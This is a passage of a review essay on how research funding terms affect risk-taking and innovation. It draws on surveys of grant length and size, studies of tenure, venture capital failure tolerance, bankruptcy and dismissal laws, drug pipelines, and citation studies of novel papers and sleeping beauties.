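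Myers and Tham see a similar difficulty in a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues, which compared researchers who had more competitive funding with those who had less competitive funding. If the two groups' output differs, it is hard to tell which feature of the funding caused the difference.

### The Pioneer Award

Better comparison groups can solve part of the problem. The NIH set up the Director's Pioneer Award in 2004 for scientists with bold plans. By 2019, it offered winners $700,000 a year before overheads for up to five years, a total of up to $3.5 million, or about twice the average R01 of around 2012. Applicants needed no preliminary data, but had to take up a new scientific direction and spend at least 51% of their research effort on the award in the first three years.

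An HHMI appointment gives the scientist more discretion than a Pioneer award does, and the chance of renewal may also make long, risky projects more appealing, according to an NIH briefing on the Pioneer award. The Pioneer award can't be renewed, so in Manso's terms it removes the penalty for early failure without promising a reward for later success. Its effort requirement could also keep a scientist working on an idea that fails in its first year, whereas an HHMI investigator could drop it.

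An evaluation commissioned by the NIH compared the 35 Pioneer winners from 2004 to 2006 with four other groups: R01 grants matched to the winners, R01 grants drawn at random from those with similar funding, 39 HHMI investigators from 2005, and Pioneer finalists who had not won. The HHMI study had no comparison with project grants of similar size or with unsuccessful candidates for the same award.

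Any gap between Pioneer winners and finalists would combine the effects of the award's money, length and freedom. Comparing the winners with HHMI investigators comes closer to testing renewal and freedom, because both groups had generous support for about five years, but HHMI chose its scientists by its own standards. The groups are also so small that only large differences would be detectable. If 40% of the HHMI investigators made a major discovery, about 71% of the Pioneer winners would have to make one for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

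The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute studied larger groups in its evaluation of the NIH's New Innovator Award, which goes to early-career scientists who have not yet had a substantial NIH grant. It compared 115 winners from 2007 to 2009 with 120 finalists who scored well but did not win. With groups this large, the same test could detect a gap between 40% and 58%. The evaluation also covers less established scientists, whom the HHMI study left out. But unsuccessful finalists can win other grants, so the comparison measures what the award adds for promising scientists, not the effect of having no funding.

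### Length and amount, varied separately

Myers and Tham separated the effect of a grant's length from that of its amount by asking about imaginary grants. They surveyed professors at about 150 American institutions in 2022 and 2023 and used the answers of 4,175 who did research. Each professor imagined receiving a grant they could spend on any research project. The survey randomly set the grant's value between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Each professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make.

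The table shows the share of professors who chose each change, and how many percentage points that share would rise or fall if the grant were twice as long or twice as large. The last two columns are calculated from Myers and Tham's estimates.

| Change in research | Share choosing it | Grant twice as long | Grant twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
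| Pursue new directions | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these effects remain statistically clear after correcting for the number of tests. Longer grants and larger grants both made professors less concerned with speed, and larger grants made them more likely to expand what they were already doing. The effect of length on risk-taking could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of about 3. Doubling a grant's length therefore probably changes the average professor's willingness to take risks very little.

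In the survey, longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured professors. Myers and Tham suggest this may be because universities evaluate untenured professors too soon for the length of a grant to matter. An assistant professor who expects a tenure decision in three years has only three years to produce something, even with a ten-year grant. However, the survey could not assign tenure at random, and tenured professors are older and better established on average, which could also explain the difference.

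Longer funding has a modest effect on risk-taking even among tenured professors. HHMI justified its move from five-year to seven-year terms partly by saying that stable support lets scientists take more risk. By a rough calculation from Myers and Tham's figures, the same extension would raise the share of tenured professors who choose riskier projects by about two percentage points. An effect that small suggests that something other than term length produced most of the near doubling of top 1% papers that Azoulay and colleagues estimated for HHMI investigators.

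The extra money doesn't obviously explain the investigators' move into new subjects either. In the survey, larger grants shifted professors towards ongoing projects and, less certainly, away from new directions. Myers and Tham suggest that starting new work may need scarce inputs, such as the right postdoctoral researcher, that more money can't quickly provide. If professors predict their own behaviour correctly, the freedom HHMI gives its investigators or its lenient first review is a more plausible explanation.

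But the survey is a weak test of HHMI's approach as a whole. Every version of the grant let professors choose their projects, so the survey can't measure the effect of that freedom. More than half of the professors said they would pursue riskier projects, which could be a response to that freedom or the answer that scientists think they should give. The grants also had no renewal review. A longer grant only gave professors more time to spend a fixed sum, so it provided less money per year.

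One more grant also changes a professor's situation less than an HHMI appointment does. The professors surveyed already had an average of about $430,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years and expected to raise another $550,000. They would still depend on other funders after the imaginary grant ended, however long it lasted.

Only 3.3% of the professors whom Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. Respondents had similar publication and grant records to non-respondents. A statistical correction based on randomly assigned reminders and incentives gave no sign of serious bias in the professors' stated preferences. Respondents also reported their salaries fairly accurately. These checks do not show that scientists can predict what they would do with a grant they have never had.

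### The price of an extra year

In a second exercise, Myers and Tham showed each professor a short grant of a stated value and asked how much a longer one would have to be worth to be equally attractive. The short grants averaged 3.5 years and $782,000. The long ones averaged 8 years, and professors found them equally attractive at about $607,000.

Myers and Tham summarise these answers by treating the value of a grant as proportional to *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ), where *A* is the amount, *D* is the length and γ is the weight on money. They estimate γ at 0.77, so professors value a 1% increase in the amount more than three times as much as a 1% increase in length. A professor with these preferences would give up about 19% of a grant's money for twice as long to spend it. For a grant of average size and length, one more year is worth about $57,000, or about $34,000 if the tenth of respondents most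 willing to trade money for time are excluded.

How much money scientists would give up for longer grants matters for programmes such as MIRA, which the NIH introduced in 2015. MIRA offered scientists more time but less money, in the hope that they would follow new directions as opportunities arose. Myers and Tham say that scientists had mixed reactions to this trade. The average professor in their survey would not give up $100,000 for one more year.

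Professors with expensive research, easy access to other funding or a greater tolerance for risk put more weight on money. A long but small grant should therefore appeal most to those whose work is cheap, who have few other sources of support, and who dislike risk. A patient funder may well want the first two groups, which include theorists outside the usual grant system. But attracting risk-averse researchers is awkward for a policy meant to encourage bold research.

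Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies for it more than what the winners then do. If they are right, a funder that copies HHMI's terms but not its selection process could end up funding quite different scientists from HHMI's.

### What professors do after tenure

Tenure gives professors lasting job security without a research grant, so it comes closer than most funding programmes to showing the effect of security alone. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines who gained tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after it. They counted "hits", which were papers in the top 5% by citations for their subfield and year, and novel papers, whose reference lists combined earlier work in unusual ways.

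Professors' publication rates rose steeply before tenure, usually peaked in the year before it, and on average stayed close to that peak afterward. Very few professors stopped publishing. The pattern was the same for people who gained tenure 6 years after their doctorates and those who took 14, so age alone does not explain it. These averages give little support to the fear that job security makes scientists idle.

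The averages hide differences between disciplines. After tenure, output held up in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Tenured biologists still need grants to pay for staff and equipment, while tenured mathematicians can continue with little outside money. The difference therefore fits Holmström's warning that weaker rewards reduce effort, but it doesn't prove him right, because laboratory scientists also work in larger teams, where students and junior colleagues may keep producing papers.

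Professors also changed what they worked on. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds started at least one new topic and about one third dropped an old one, though almost all continued at least one earlier topic. The share of novel papers rose, and a professor's most novel paper was more likely to appear after tenure than chance would predict. Supporters of job security hope for this result. However, novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break in the tenure year, so growing experience could be part of the reason.

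However, both the number and the share of a professor's papers that became hits generally fell after tenure. Lower overall output can't explain the fall in number, since the average professor published more per year after tenure than in the five years before it. Each professor's single most-cited paper, after adjustment for field and year, also tended to appear before tenure, when failure could still have cost them their job. This counts against the possibility that tenured professors had fewer hits but more extraordinary successes, as a riskier set of projects might produce and a funder seeking breakthroughs would want.

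### Three explanations for the missing hits

Tripodi and colleagues' comparison of topics casts doubt on the explanation that hits fall after tenure because professors take more risks and fail more often. Among the roughly 5,000 professors whose topics they could compare, papers on new topics after tenure were more novel and more likely to be hits than papers that continued old ones. If risk-taking were the main reason for the fall, the papers on new topics should have been less likely to be hits. Tripodi and colleagues still regard their results as largely consistent with the risk-taking explanation, though they don't claim to have shown that tenure causes the change.

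The second explanation is that professors exhaust their old topics. Before tenure, papers on the topics that professors later kept had the highest hit rate of all, but after tenure, papers on those same topics did much worse. If so, a funder should help scientists move on sooner. But the comparison makes new topics look better than they are, because it includes only professors who managed to establish one. A single paper on an unfamiliar subject that shared no references with the author's other work counted as isolated, not as a new topic, and attempts that produced no paper did not appear in the data.

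Selection could also produce much of the fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists publish ten papers before the tenure decision and ten after it, and every paper has a 10% chance of becoming a hit. Each scientist averages one hit in each period. If universities give tenure only to people with at least one early hit, those who get it will average about 1.5 hits before the decision and 1.0 after it. Their hits fall by about a third even though each paper's chance of becoming a hit hasn't changed. The fall could also look gradual, because a committee knows more about the reception of a paper published four years ago than of one published last month.

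Tripodi and colleagues compared the tenured professors with several groups on other career paths, including people from similar doctoral programmes who moved to Europe or joined American government laboratories, and colleagues at two universities whose jobs did not lead to tenure. None of these groups showed the sharp change in publication rates, and their most-cited papers fell at random points in the sequence. This makes a general effect of ageing less likely but does not rule out selection, because these researchers had not all passed a demanding test of their early papers at the same point in their careers. Following people who were denied tenure would help, and Tripodi and colleagues suggest that later studies might include them.

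Even if tenure does reduce the number of hits, funders should not necessarily review early. The tenure track gives people several years before a single severe decision, and the professors in the study produced many of their most-cited papers in those years. HHMI's lenient first review followed by a stricter one is closer to that arrangement than to tenure, which permanently removes the threat of losing the position. The study is therefore stronger evidence against permanent security than against a long wait before a serious review.

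A deadline by which scientists must all meet the same standard may also make their publication rates more similar. In every discipline, differences between professors' publication rates shrank as tenure approached, were smallest in the year before it and widened again afterwards. A funder that wants dependable results may welcome that similarity, but one that depends on a few exceptional results has more reason to value the wider variation after tenure.

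The table sets out the findings by the term that varied.

| Term that varied | Design | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant length | Myers and Tham: 4,175 professors, imaginary grants of 2 to 10 years | Less concern with speed; more risk-taking only among the tenured | Stated intentions; total money fixed, so less per year |
| Grant amount | The same survey, $100,000 to $2 million | Less concern with speed; more expansion of ongoing projects | Stated intentions; one grant among several |
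| Job security, effect on output | Tripodi and colleagues: 12,611 professors, five years before and after tenure | Stable in laboratory fields, lower in the others | Fields differ in more than their need for grants |
| Job security, effect on novelty | The same professors | More novel papers and many new topics | No sharp break at tenure |
| Job security, effect on impact | The same professors | Fewer top 5% papers; most-cited paper usually before tenure | Includes only people who won tenure |

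## Corporate finance evidence on failure tolerance and innovation

Venture capital (VC) firms usually invest in young companies in stages, so they repeatedly have to decide whether to keep funding a company that has fallen behind. Some wait much longer than others before giving up. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) compared companies backed by different VC firms and found that those with more failure-tolerant investors were significantly more innovative. Tian and Wang (2010), a draft revised before publication, gives the method in detail and the size of the effect.

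### How long investors kept funding failures

Tian and Wang measured venture capital (VC) firms' tolerance for failure using 18,546 ventures that had received VC money since 1980 and eventually failed. They counted a venture as failed if its investors wrote it off or if it went ten years without new funding. For each VC firm, they calculated the average time from its first investment in a failed venture until it stopped funding that venture, giving more weight to larger investments. They treated a longer average as greater tolerance.

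They then looked at 1,848 ventures that went public between 1985 and 2006. Each venture got the tolerance score its lead investor had when it first invested, so the venture's later success could not affect the score. Lead investors had waited about 2.6 years on average, with 1.8 years at the 25th percentile and 3.4 years at the 75th.

In their draft, Tian and Wang report that a wait of 3.4 years rather than 1.8 is associated with 50.4% more patents a year. They got this figure by multiplying the 89% difference in waiting time by their estimate that a 1% longer wait is associated with 0.567% more patents. That shortcut is accurate only for small changes, and compounding the same estimate gives 43%. The table applies the compounded calculation to the draft's other estimates.

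| Ventures compared | More patents a year | More citations per patent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 38% |
| Only those with at least one patent | 27% | 27% |
| Same VC firm at different times | 61% | 54% |
| First funded in a recession | 246% | 232% |
| First funded at another time | 54% | 51% |
| First funded at an early stage | 96% | 93% |
| First funded at a later stage | 39% | 33% |

Roughly three quarters of the yearly records contain no patents. Zero has no logarithm, so Tian and Wang added 0.1 to every count before taking logs. On that scale, going from no patents to one is as large a change as going from one to twelve, so the 43% depends heavily on whether companies patent at all. Tian and Wang report that they reached the same conclusion using methods designed for counts with many zeros, but 27% is probably the safer figure for a company that does patent.

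### Did patient investors pick better ventures?

Patient investors may simply have chosen better ventures. To test this, Tian and Wang compared each VC firm with itself at different times, which removes the effect of any skill that stayed constant. The estimated link between patience and patents grew stronger, and it changed little when they also adjusted for the firm's age, the money it had raised and its past successes. In another test, they removed the 78% of the variation in waiting time that the firm's identity, experience, industry and the year could predict. The remaining variation was about as closely related to patents as the original measure.

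The measure is inherently linked to the VC firm's age, because a firm that started three years ago can't have supported a failing venture for five years. Excluding lead investors less than five years old made little difference to the result, so this link doesn't seem to explain it.

Tian and Wang also found that failure tolerance had a larger effect in ventures first funded in recessions, in early-stage ventures, and in industries where innovation is difficult, such as drugs. They argue that real tolerance should help most where failure is likely, whereas skill at choosing good ventures should be most evident where little goes wrong.

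This argument is suggestive but not decisive. Skill in choosing companies might also matter most in a recession, when weak companies that would survive a boom fail. The recession estimate is also too large to take at face value. It is based on about 300 companies, and the method can use only those whose lead investor backed at least one other company in the group. The difference between early and later stages is smaller and based on more companies, so it deserves more weight.

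Who owns a company after it goes public may also matter. Companies in the sample patented more when institutions, such as pension funds, held more of their shares. Tian and Wang note that this agrees with Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2009). In Tian and Wang's data this is only a correlation, and institutions may prefer to buy shares in companies that are already innovative.

### Tolerance or slowness to learn

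An investor could also wait a long time because it is slow to take in bad news. This is hard to distinguish from tolerance in Tian and Wang's own model. The investor in the model starts with an estimate of a venture's value and revises it after each progress report. An investor counts as more tolerant if it considers each report less reliable.

As an invented example, suppose an investor expects a venture to be worth 1, but reports on its progress put its value at −0.6 on average. An investor that trusts one report as much as its initial estimate will stop funding the venture after the second report, while one that trusts the reports half as much will stop after the fourth. Tian and Wang regard both as rational, since nobody knows how reliable early reports on a new technology are.

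On this definition, tolerance means learning slowly from early results. Slow learning is right if early reports on novel ventures are mostly noise, and in that case the finding suggests that many investors took them too seriously.

Tian and Wang measured how investors had treated past failures, not how founders expected to be treated if they failed. They therefore did not test the promise of tolerance central to Manso's theory, which works by making researchers willing to take more risks. Patient investors could raise innovation just by keeping good ventures alive after a bad start, even if no founder took more risks as a result.

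Tian and Wang reject the explanation that patient investors don't know how to stop funding struggling companies. They found that VC firms waited longer as they gained experience, whereas incompetence should have faded. They also argue that an inability to stop shouldn't go with better results. This second argument is weaker, because an investor that never stopped funding anything would also rescue the few slow starters. The sample would include those successes and leave out the money wasted on everything else.

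Having money also makes it easier to be patient. The published version reports that VC firms were less tolerant of failure when they were short of capital or their managers worried about their careers, and that inexperienced firms were more exposed to both pressures. Tian and Wang adjusted for the funds each firm had raised, but the effects of tolerance and money are hard to separate here, as they are with HHMI, whose investigators had more money as well as more time.

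### Ventures that never reached the stock market

The average lead VC firm had taken only 24% of its ventures public, so the study measures how patience affects the successes but not how much it costs across the other three quarters. As a rough illustration, suppose a quarter of ventures succeed whether or not the investor is patient, and each success takes five years of funding. An impatient investor who drops failures after 1.8 years then funds each venture for an average of 2.6 years, while a patient one who drops them after 3.4 years funds each for 3.8.

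For the same money, the patient investor backs about a third fewer ventures, so each of its successes has to produce 46% more to match the total from a less patient one. The estimate of 43% more patents falls just short of that, and the estimate of 27% falls well short. The patient investor is ahead on citations, though, because among companies that patented, 27% more patents with 27% more citations each comes to about 60% more citations. Patience should also save some ventures that would otherwise have failed. Even on the 27% estimate for patents, the patient investor would match the other's patents if patience raised the share of ventures that succeed from 25% to about 29%.

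The sample also leaves out ventures that a patient investor refused to fund. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's theory predicts that these will include some of the boldest. Public companies may also be a poor place to look for exploration. *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* (Gao, Hsu and Li, 2018) compared patents from 1997 to 2008 and found that public companies' patents relied more on existing knowledge, while private companies' patents were broader and more exploratory.

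*From Failure to Innovation* (Zhang, 2025) examines failure among 7,808 start-ups backed by the venture capital arms of 329 large companies. Start-ups that failed had a larger share of their patents in fields that were new to the parent company. The parent was more likely to cite those patents than the failed start-up's other patents, particularly after the start-up closed. It often bought patents from failed start-ups and hired inventors with expertise it lacked. It then tended to work in neighbouring or broader areas instead of continuing the start-up's exact research.

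The parent companies may have been moving into those fields anyway, so Zhang's findings don't prove that the failures caused the later work. They do suggest that stopping a project destroys less value when someone takes over its people and results. Studies that count only successes miss the value preserved this way, whether or not the investor was patient.

### Bankruptcy laws that spare the debtor

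A change in bankruptcy law affects many companies at once, whether or not they wanted it, whereas patient investors choose their own ventures. Creditor-friendly laws let lenders take control of a company that can't pay its debts and sell its assets, while debtor-friendly laws let its managers keep running it. *Bankruptcy Codes and Innovation* (Acharya and Subramanian, 2009) argues that indebted companies avoid risky projects when failure is likely to lead to liquidation.

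Acharya and Subramanian used US patents that foreign companies obtained between 1978 and 2002 and an index that scores creditors' rights in each country from 0 to 4. Twelve countries changed their score during the period. A draft of the paper (Acharya and Subramanian, 2008) lists seven that weakened creditors' rights, including Canada, Israel and Sweden, and five that strengthened them, including Denmark and Russia. Like the HHMI study, the paper uses difference-in-differences.

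Compared with countries that made no change, those that weakened creditors' rights had 10.7% more patents and 15.4% more citations, while those that strengthened them had 9.7% fewer patents and 13.3% fewer citations. For each outcome, both percentages come from a single estimate, because the calculation treats strengthening as the exact reverse of weakening. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures whether only one of the two changes had an effect.

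More convincingly, the effect was concentrated in more innovative industries, as the theory predicts. When countries weakened creditors' rights, an industry gained 11.5% more patents than the next less innovative one. In countries that made no change, adjacent industries did not differ. Patents responded only after two years, which is plausible given how long research takes.

However, the reforms coincided with other economic changes. Finland weakened creditors' rights in 1993, after its economy had shrunk by about 14%, and abolished limits on foreign ownership as part of the same recovery programme. Indonesia changed its law during the crisis of 1998. A recovering economy with new foreign investors might well patent more, especially in technology. On two of the three measures of innovation, the countries that changed their laws also diverged from the others before the change. That early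 difference disappeared when Acharya and Subramanian excluded countries that had strengthened their patent laws at around the same time, and the main result remained.

The draft also lists the United Kingdom among the countries that strengthened creditors' rights, but later describes the British reform of 1985 as weakening them. This classification could affect the results, because the group has only five countries and the United Kingdom is one of its larger economies.

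Other evidence supports the opposite policy, stronger rights for lenders. The finance researcher William Mann studied American court decisions that made it easier for lenders to claim a borrower's patents and whose timing was effectively random. Companies with patents then borrowed, invested and patented more, and their patents covered a wider range of technologies. Both results may be right, because stronger rights for lenders make failure more painful for borrowers but also make lenders more willing to lend. Babina, Koudijs and Li describe the same trade-off for small businesses in *Bankruptcy rules and innovation* and call it an open question which effect is larger. A research funder faces a similar trade-off if donors give less to a programme they think is too forgiving of failure.

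### Protection against dismissal

Employment law gives a more direct test of job security. Employers in most American states could traditionally dismiss workers at any time and for almost any reason. Courts later adopted exceptions, including a good-faith exception, which stops an employer from firing someone to avoid paying a benefit it owes them.

A draft of *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* estimates that the good-faith exception increased patents by 12.2% and citations by 18.8%. The effect was clear only in highly innovative industries. Patents per employee and per dollar of research spending also rose, which the draft presents as a sign of greater effort.

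In the published version of the American study, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014) say that the laws produced these results by stopping employers from exploiting an employee after an innovation has succeeded, for example by threatening dismissal to keep more of the profit. People often cite the results as evidence for tolerating failure instead. *Labor Laws and Innovation*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, did make that argument. It studied dismissal laws in several countries and suggested that strict laws let a company commit itself not to punish short-run failures.

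Under that explanation, the laws protect the reward for success. This still fits Manso's theory, in which exploration depends on the funder keeping its promise of a later reward. But it supports making sure that successful scientists get the renewal, credit and freedom the funder promised them, rather than making the first review lenient.

Laws that protect jobs can also reduce employment, which patent counts don't measure. *The Costs of Wrongful Discharge Laws* found no robust effect on employment from the good-faith exception, but found that the implied-contract exception, which treats an employer's assurances as a contract, lowered the share of people in work by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. Earlier studies of the same laws had produced estimates ranging from no effect to very large losses.

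### Laws adopted at different dates

Econometricians have since criticised the standard method for analysing laws that different places adopt at different times. It compares places that have just changed their law with all the others, including those that changed theirs years earlier. If a law's effect grows over time, the earlier adopters are a misleading comparison.

In a hypothetical example, one state adopts a law and its patents rise from 100 to 110, 120 and 130 over the next three years. A second state adopts the same law in the third of those years, and its patents rise from 100 to 110. Both states gained 10 patents that year, so comparing them would suggest that the law had no effect in the second state. If the first state's gains had been accelerating, the law would appear to have reduced patenting in the second.

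This problem could affect the bankruptcy study because the effects it found appeared only after two years. The problem is probably limited, since most of the 85 countries in the data never changed their law and can serve as a clean comparison. Effects that grow over time also usually make the standard estimate too low, so the criticism doesn't show that the published effects are too large. But a figure such as 10.7% may be an average of comparisons that make no sense individually. Newer methods can address this by using only places without the law as the comparison group, though they can't separate the effect of Finland's bankruptcy reform from that of the rest of its recovery programme.

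### How a law can change patents without changing invention

Patents record only inventions that worked, as Acharya and Subramanian acknowledge, so these studies can't measure how many attempts failed. If a lenient law led companies to start twice as many risky projects and most of them failed, the patent count would rise with the successes but leave out the failures.

Laws can also affect how often companies patent their inventions. Mann reports that by 2013, 40% of American companies with patents had at some point pledged them as security for a loan. For such companies, a change in creditors' rights changes the value of a patent and therefore the incentive to apply for one. Dismissal laws might have a similar effect if an employer with less power over its inventors files patents to secure its claim to their work.

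Foreign companies that sell to the United States have more reason to patent there, which further complicates the evidence. Acharya and Subramanian's results held after they adjusted for trade with the United States. They also found that innovative industries grew more slowly, relative to other industries, where creditors had stronger rights. This finding supports their results without relying on foreign companies' patents, although growth reflects much more than invention.

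Citations help separate important patents from trivial ones, but Tian and Wang used the average number per patent, which can rise when ordinary patents get a little better. A funder seeking breakthroughs would want to know whether companies with patient investors produced more very highly cited patents. Azoulay and colleagues tried to answer the equivalent question for papers.

### Drug companies with only one candidate

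Patience looks much worse in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004), which followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Trials normally have three phases, each larger and more expensive than the last. Small companies that had never developed a successful drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from the first phase to the second. Their second-phase results were much less promising, however, and fewer of their candidates reached the third phase or won approval.

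The pattern was stronger in small companies with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with a single viable product were reluctant to abandon it, even when doing so would have been better for shareholders. Managers of established companies had other drugs to work on and gave up weak ones more readily.

However, a company can have a low success rate without being wasteful. Suppose six candidates have chances of success of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A company that tests the best three can expect 1.2 successes, a success rate of 40%. A company that tests all six can expect 1.55 successes, a rate of about 26%. Whether the extra trials are worthwhile depends on their cost.

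Companies may also have commercial reasons for advancing a drug, since expected profits as well as scientific promise affect which compounds they test. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, addresses this problem in its comparison of biotech and established companies. Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation still fits their finding about cash best, since managers can put off an unwelcome decision for longer when they have cash.

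People can find it easier to stop a project when their own position is secure, which may explain why the drug company results seem to conflict with Tian and Wang's finding that waiting longer went with more innovation. Ending the project at a company with one drug could end the company and everyone's job, while a manager with ten drugs can drop one and keep working. Security also makes it easier for HHMI investigators to stop projects. A scientist whose grant pays for one named project is closer to the position of the small drug company.

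### Grants without a market test

Venture capitalists face limits on their patience that grant funders don't. They lose their own and their clients' money when they wait too long, and most VC funds have to sell their investments within ten years. Even the most tolerant lead investor in Tian and Wang's sample had waited less than seven years on average. When Tian and Wang allowed the benefit of waiting to level off, they estimated that it peaked at about 4.4 years. The levelling-off was not statistically significant, so 4.4 years isn't a reliable optimum, but the data offer little support for waiting much longer. The data also provide little evidence about one-year reviews, because three quarters of the lead investors had waited at least 1.8 years.

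Founders also own shares in their companies, so a late success can make them rich. The VC evidence therefore concerns patience combined with a large delayed reward, as in Ederer and Manso's exploration contract, and we can infer little from it about grants that offer only security.

A failing start-up eventually runs out of people willing to pay for it, but a failing research programme can continue for as long as its funder renews it, and the funder may never see a loss in its accounts. A funder that copies venture capitalists' patience without the limits on it could get results more like those of the cash-rich drug companies. It needs to set limits itself, for example by agreeing with the researchers at the start which results would lead them to stop. It could then pay the researchers to write up what they learned and help them move to another project, doing deliberately what Zhang's corporate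 investors did for their own benefit.

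## Citation studies of late recognition and short evaluation windows

A funder that sets its own stopping rules needs evidence before it has to decide. Citations are an obvious candidate because they are easy to count and come mostly from people outside the project. But citation rankings depend on the citation window, the number of years after publication that the count covers.

Suppose one paper gets ten citations a year for four years and two a year after that. Another gets one, two and four in its first three years and 12 a year from then on. The first paper leads by 30 to 7 after three years but trails by 62 to 151 after fifteen. A funder that compared them after three years would renew the wrong project. Such mistakes would make reviews less accurate, and if they affected novel work more often than other work, they would also push researchers towards safe projects.

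### Scoring novelty from a reference list

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tested whether novel papers gain recognition more slowly. They scored a paper's novelty by the new pairs of journals in its reference list. A pair is new if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both journals. A new pair adds more to the score if papers in the previous three years had cited the two journals alongside different sets of journals.

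The table shows how often papers had cited each of three journals together with three others. The rows for A and B come from Wang and colleagues' illustration, and the row for C is invented.

| Journal | Cited with X | Cited with Y | Cited with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The similarity of A and B is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two rows' lengths, or (3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49) = 0.81. The pair's difficulty is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.19. The difficulty is 0.94 for A and C and 0.62 for B and C. A paper that cited all three journals, with every pair new, would score the sum of the three difficulties, about 1.8. More than half of that comes from A and C, the two journals with the least in common.

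One of the highest scores in the data belongs to a 2001 paper by Peter Klein, then an HHMI investigator, and his colleagues. They discovered that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps keep genes switched off. The paper cited 42 journals, forming 861 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, mostly between a journal on gene expression and journals on psychiatry or pharmacology, and they gave the paper a score of 6.89. It later ranked among the most cited 1% of papers in its field.

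### Novel papers after three years and after fifteen

Wang and colleagues scored 661,643 research articles from 2001 and counted their citations up to 2015. About 89% contained no new pair. The researchers called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its subject, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but a lower score. They adjusted their comparisons for subject, number of authors, international collaboration and length of the reference list.

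Citations to highly novel papers were 18% more dispersed than citations to papers with no new pairs. After 15 years, the highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of being in the top 10% instead of the middle 80%, and 15% higher odds of being in the bottom 10%, as one would expect from exploration.

The next table compares the odds of being a top 1% paper for papers with and without new pairs. The percentages are calculated from the study's estimates, and an asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

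| Citation window | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −27% | −24% |
| 2 years | −25% | −19% |
| 3 years | −3%* | −10% |
| 4 years | +15% | −7% |
| 5 years | +17% | −4%* |
| 7 years | +28% | +2%* |
| 10 years | +43% | +9% |
| 15 years | +57% | +13% |

Highly novel papers look worse than ordinary ones in a two-year window and about the same in a three-year window. Their advantage appears in the fourth year and keeps growing. Moderately novel papers take nine years to show a clear advantage. These windows count the year of publication as the first year, so a three-year window covers only a little over two years for a paper published in December 2001.

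The advantage is small in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance after 15 years. Highly novel papers are also so rare that, on the same estimates, nearly nine in ten top papers would contain no new pair. A funder could therefore find most future top papers without looking for this kind of novelty, though it would miss some unusual ones.

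Much of the delay occurs because recognition comes from other fields. After 15 years, highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited from outside their own field, but no clear advantage within it. For the first seven years, they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited in their own field. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, which are based on two years of citations. A panel of specialists from the researcher's own field may therefore underrate such a paper, as early citation counts do, and for the same reason.

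The delay also complicates some comparisons of funders. When Azoulay and colleagues counted citations, the newest papers in their sample had been out for little more than a year. If HHMI investigators did more novel work than the comparison group, their later papers may have been better than their citation counts suggest. Slow recognition could also explain part of the drop in hit papers that Tripodi and colleagues found after tenure, when professors' papers became more novel.

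### Sleeping beauties

A delay of four to nine years is short compared with the best-known examples of late recognition. Citation researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if it attracts little notice for a long time and then suddenly becomes popular. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) devised a score for this pattern, the beauty coefficient, and applied it to 22 million papers with at least one citation.

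They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, *c*₀, to its citations in its best year, *c*ₘ, which comes *m* years after publication. The coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below that line each year:

*B* = Σ [ (*c*ₘ − *c*₀)·*t*/*m* + *c*₀ − *c*ₜ ] / max(1, *c*ₜ), for *t* from 0 to *m*

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t*. Dividing by *c*ₜ gives less weight to years in which the paper was already cited often. A paper scores zero if its citations rise steadily to their peak. It scores 90 if it has no citations until it gets 20 in its tenth year, and 40 if it gets those 20 in its fifth year instead.

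The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on adsorption whose citations began rising sharply in 2002. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data also began rising sharply in 2002, and those to a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen did so in 1994. Researchers in other fields revived many of the highest-scoring papers. For about 80% of the top 1,000, at least three quarters of citations came from outside the paper's own discipline.

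Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, because the scores form a continuous range with no natural gap between ordinary papers and extreme ones. A continuous range is a good reason to distrust any fixed definition, but it doesn't make extreme cases common. The top 1,000 papers are about one in 22,000 of the sample.

The top 1% is a much larger group, about 224,000 papers, and a score of only 33 is enough to join it. A paper that had no citations until its tenth year, when it got eight, would qualify. Even the top 1,000 could include a paper that nobody cited until its fiftieth year, when it got 13 citations. A high coefficient shows that a paper became popular late, though its popularity may still be modest.

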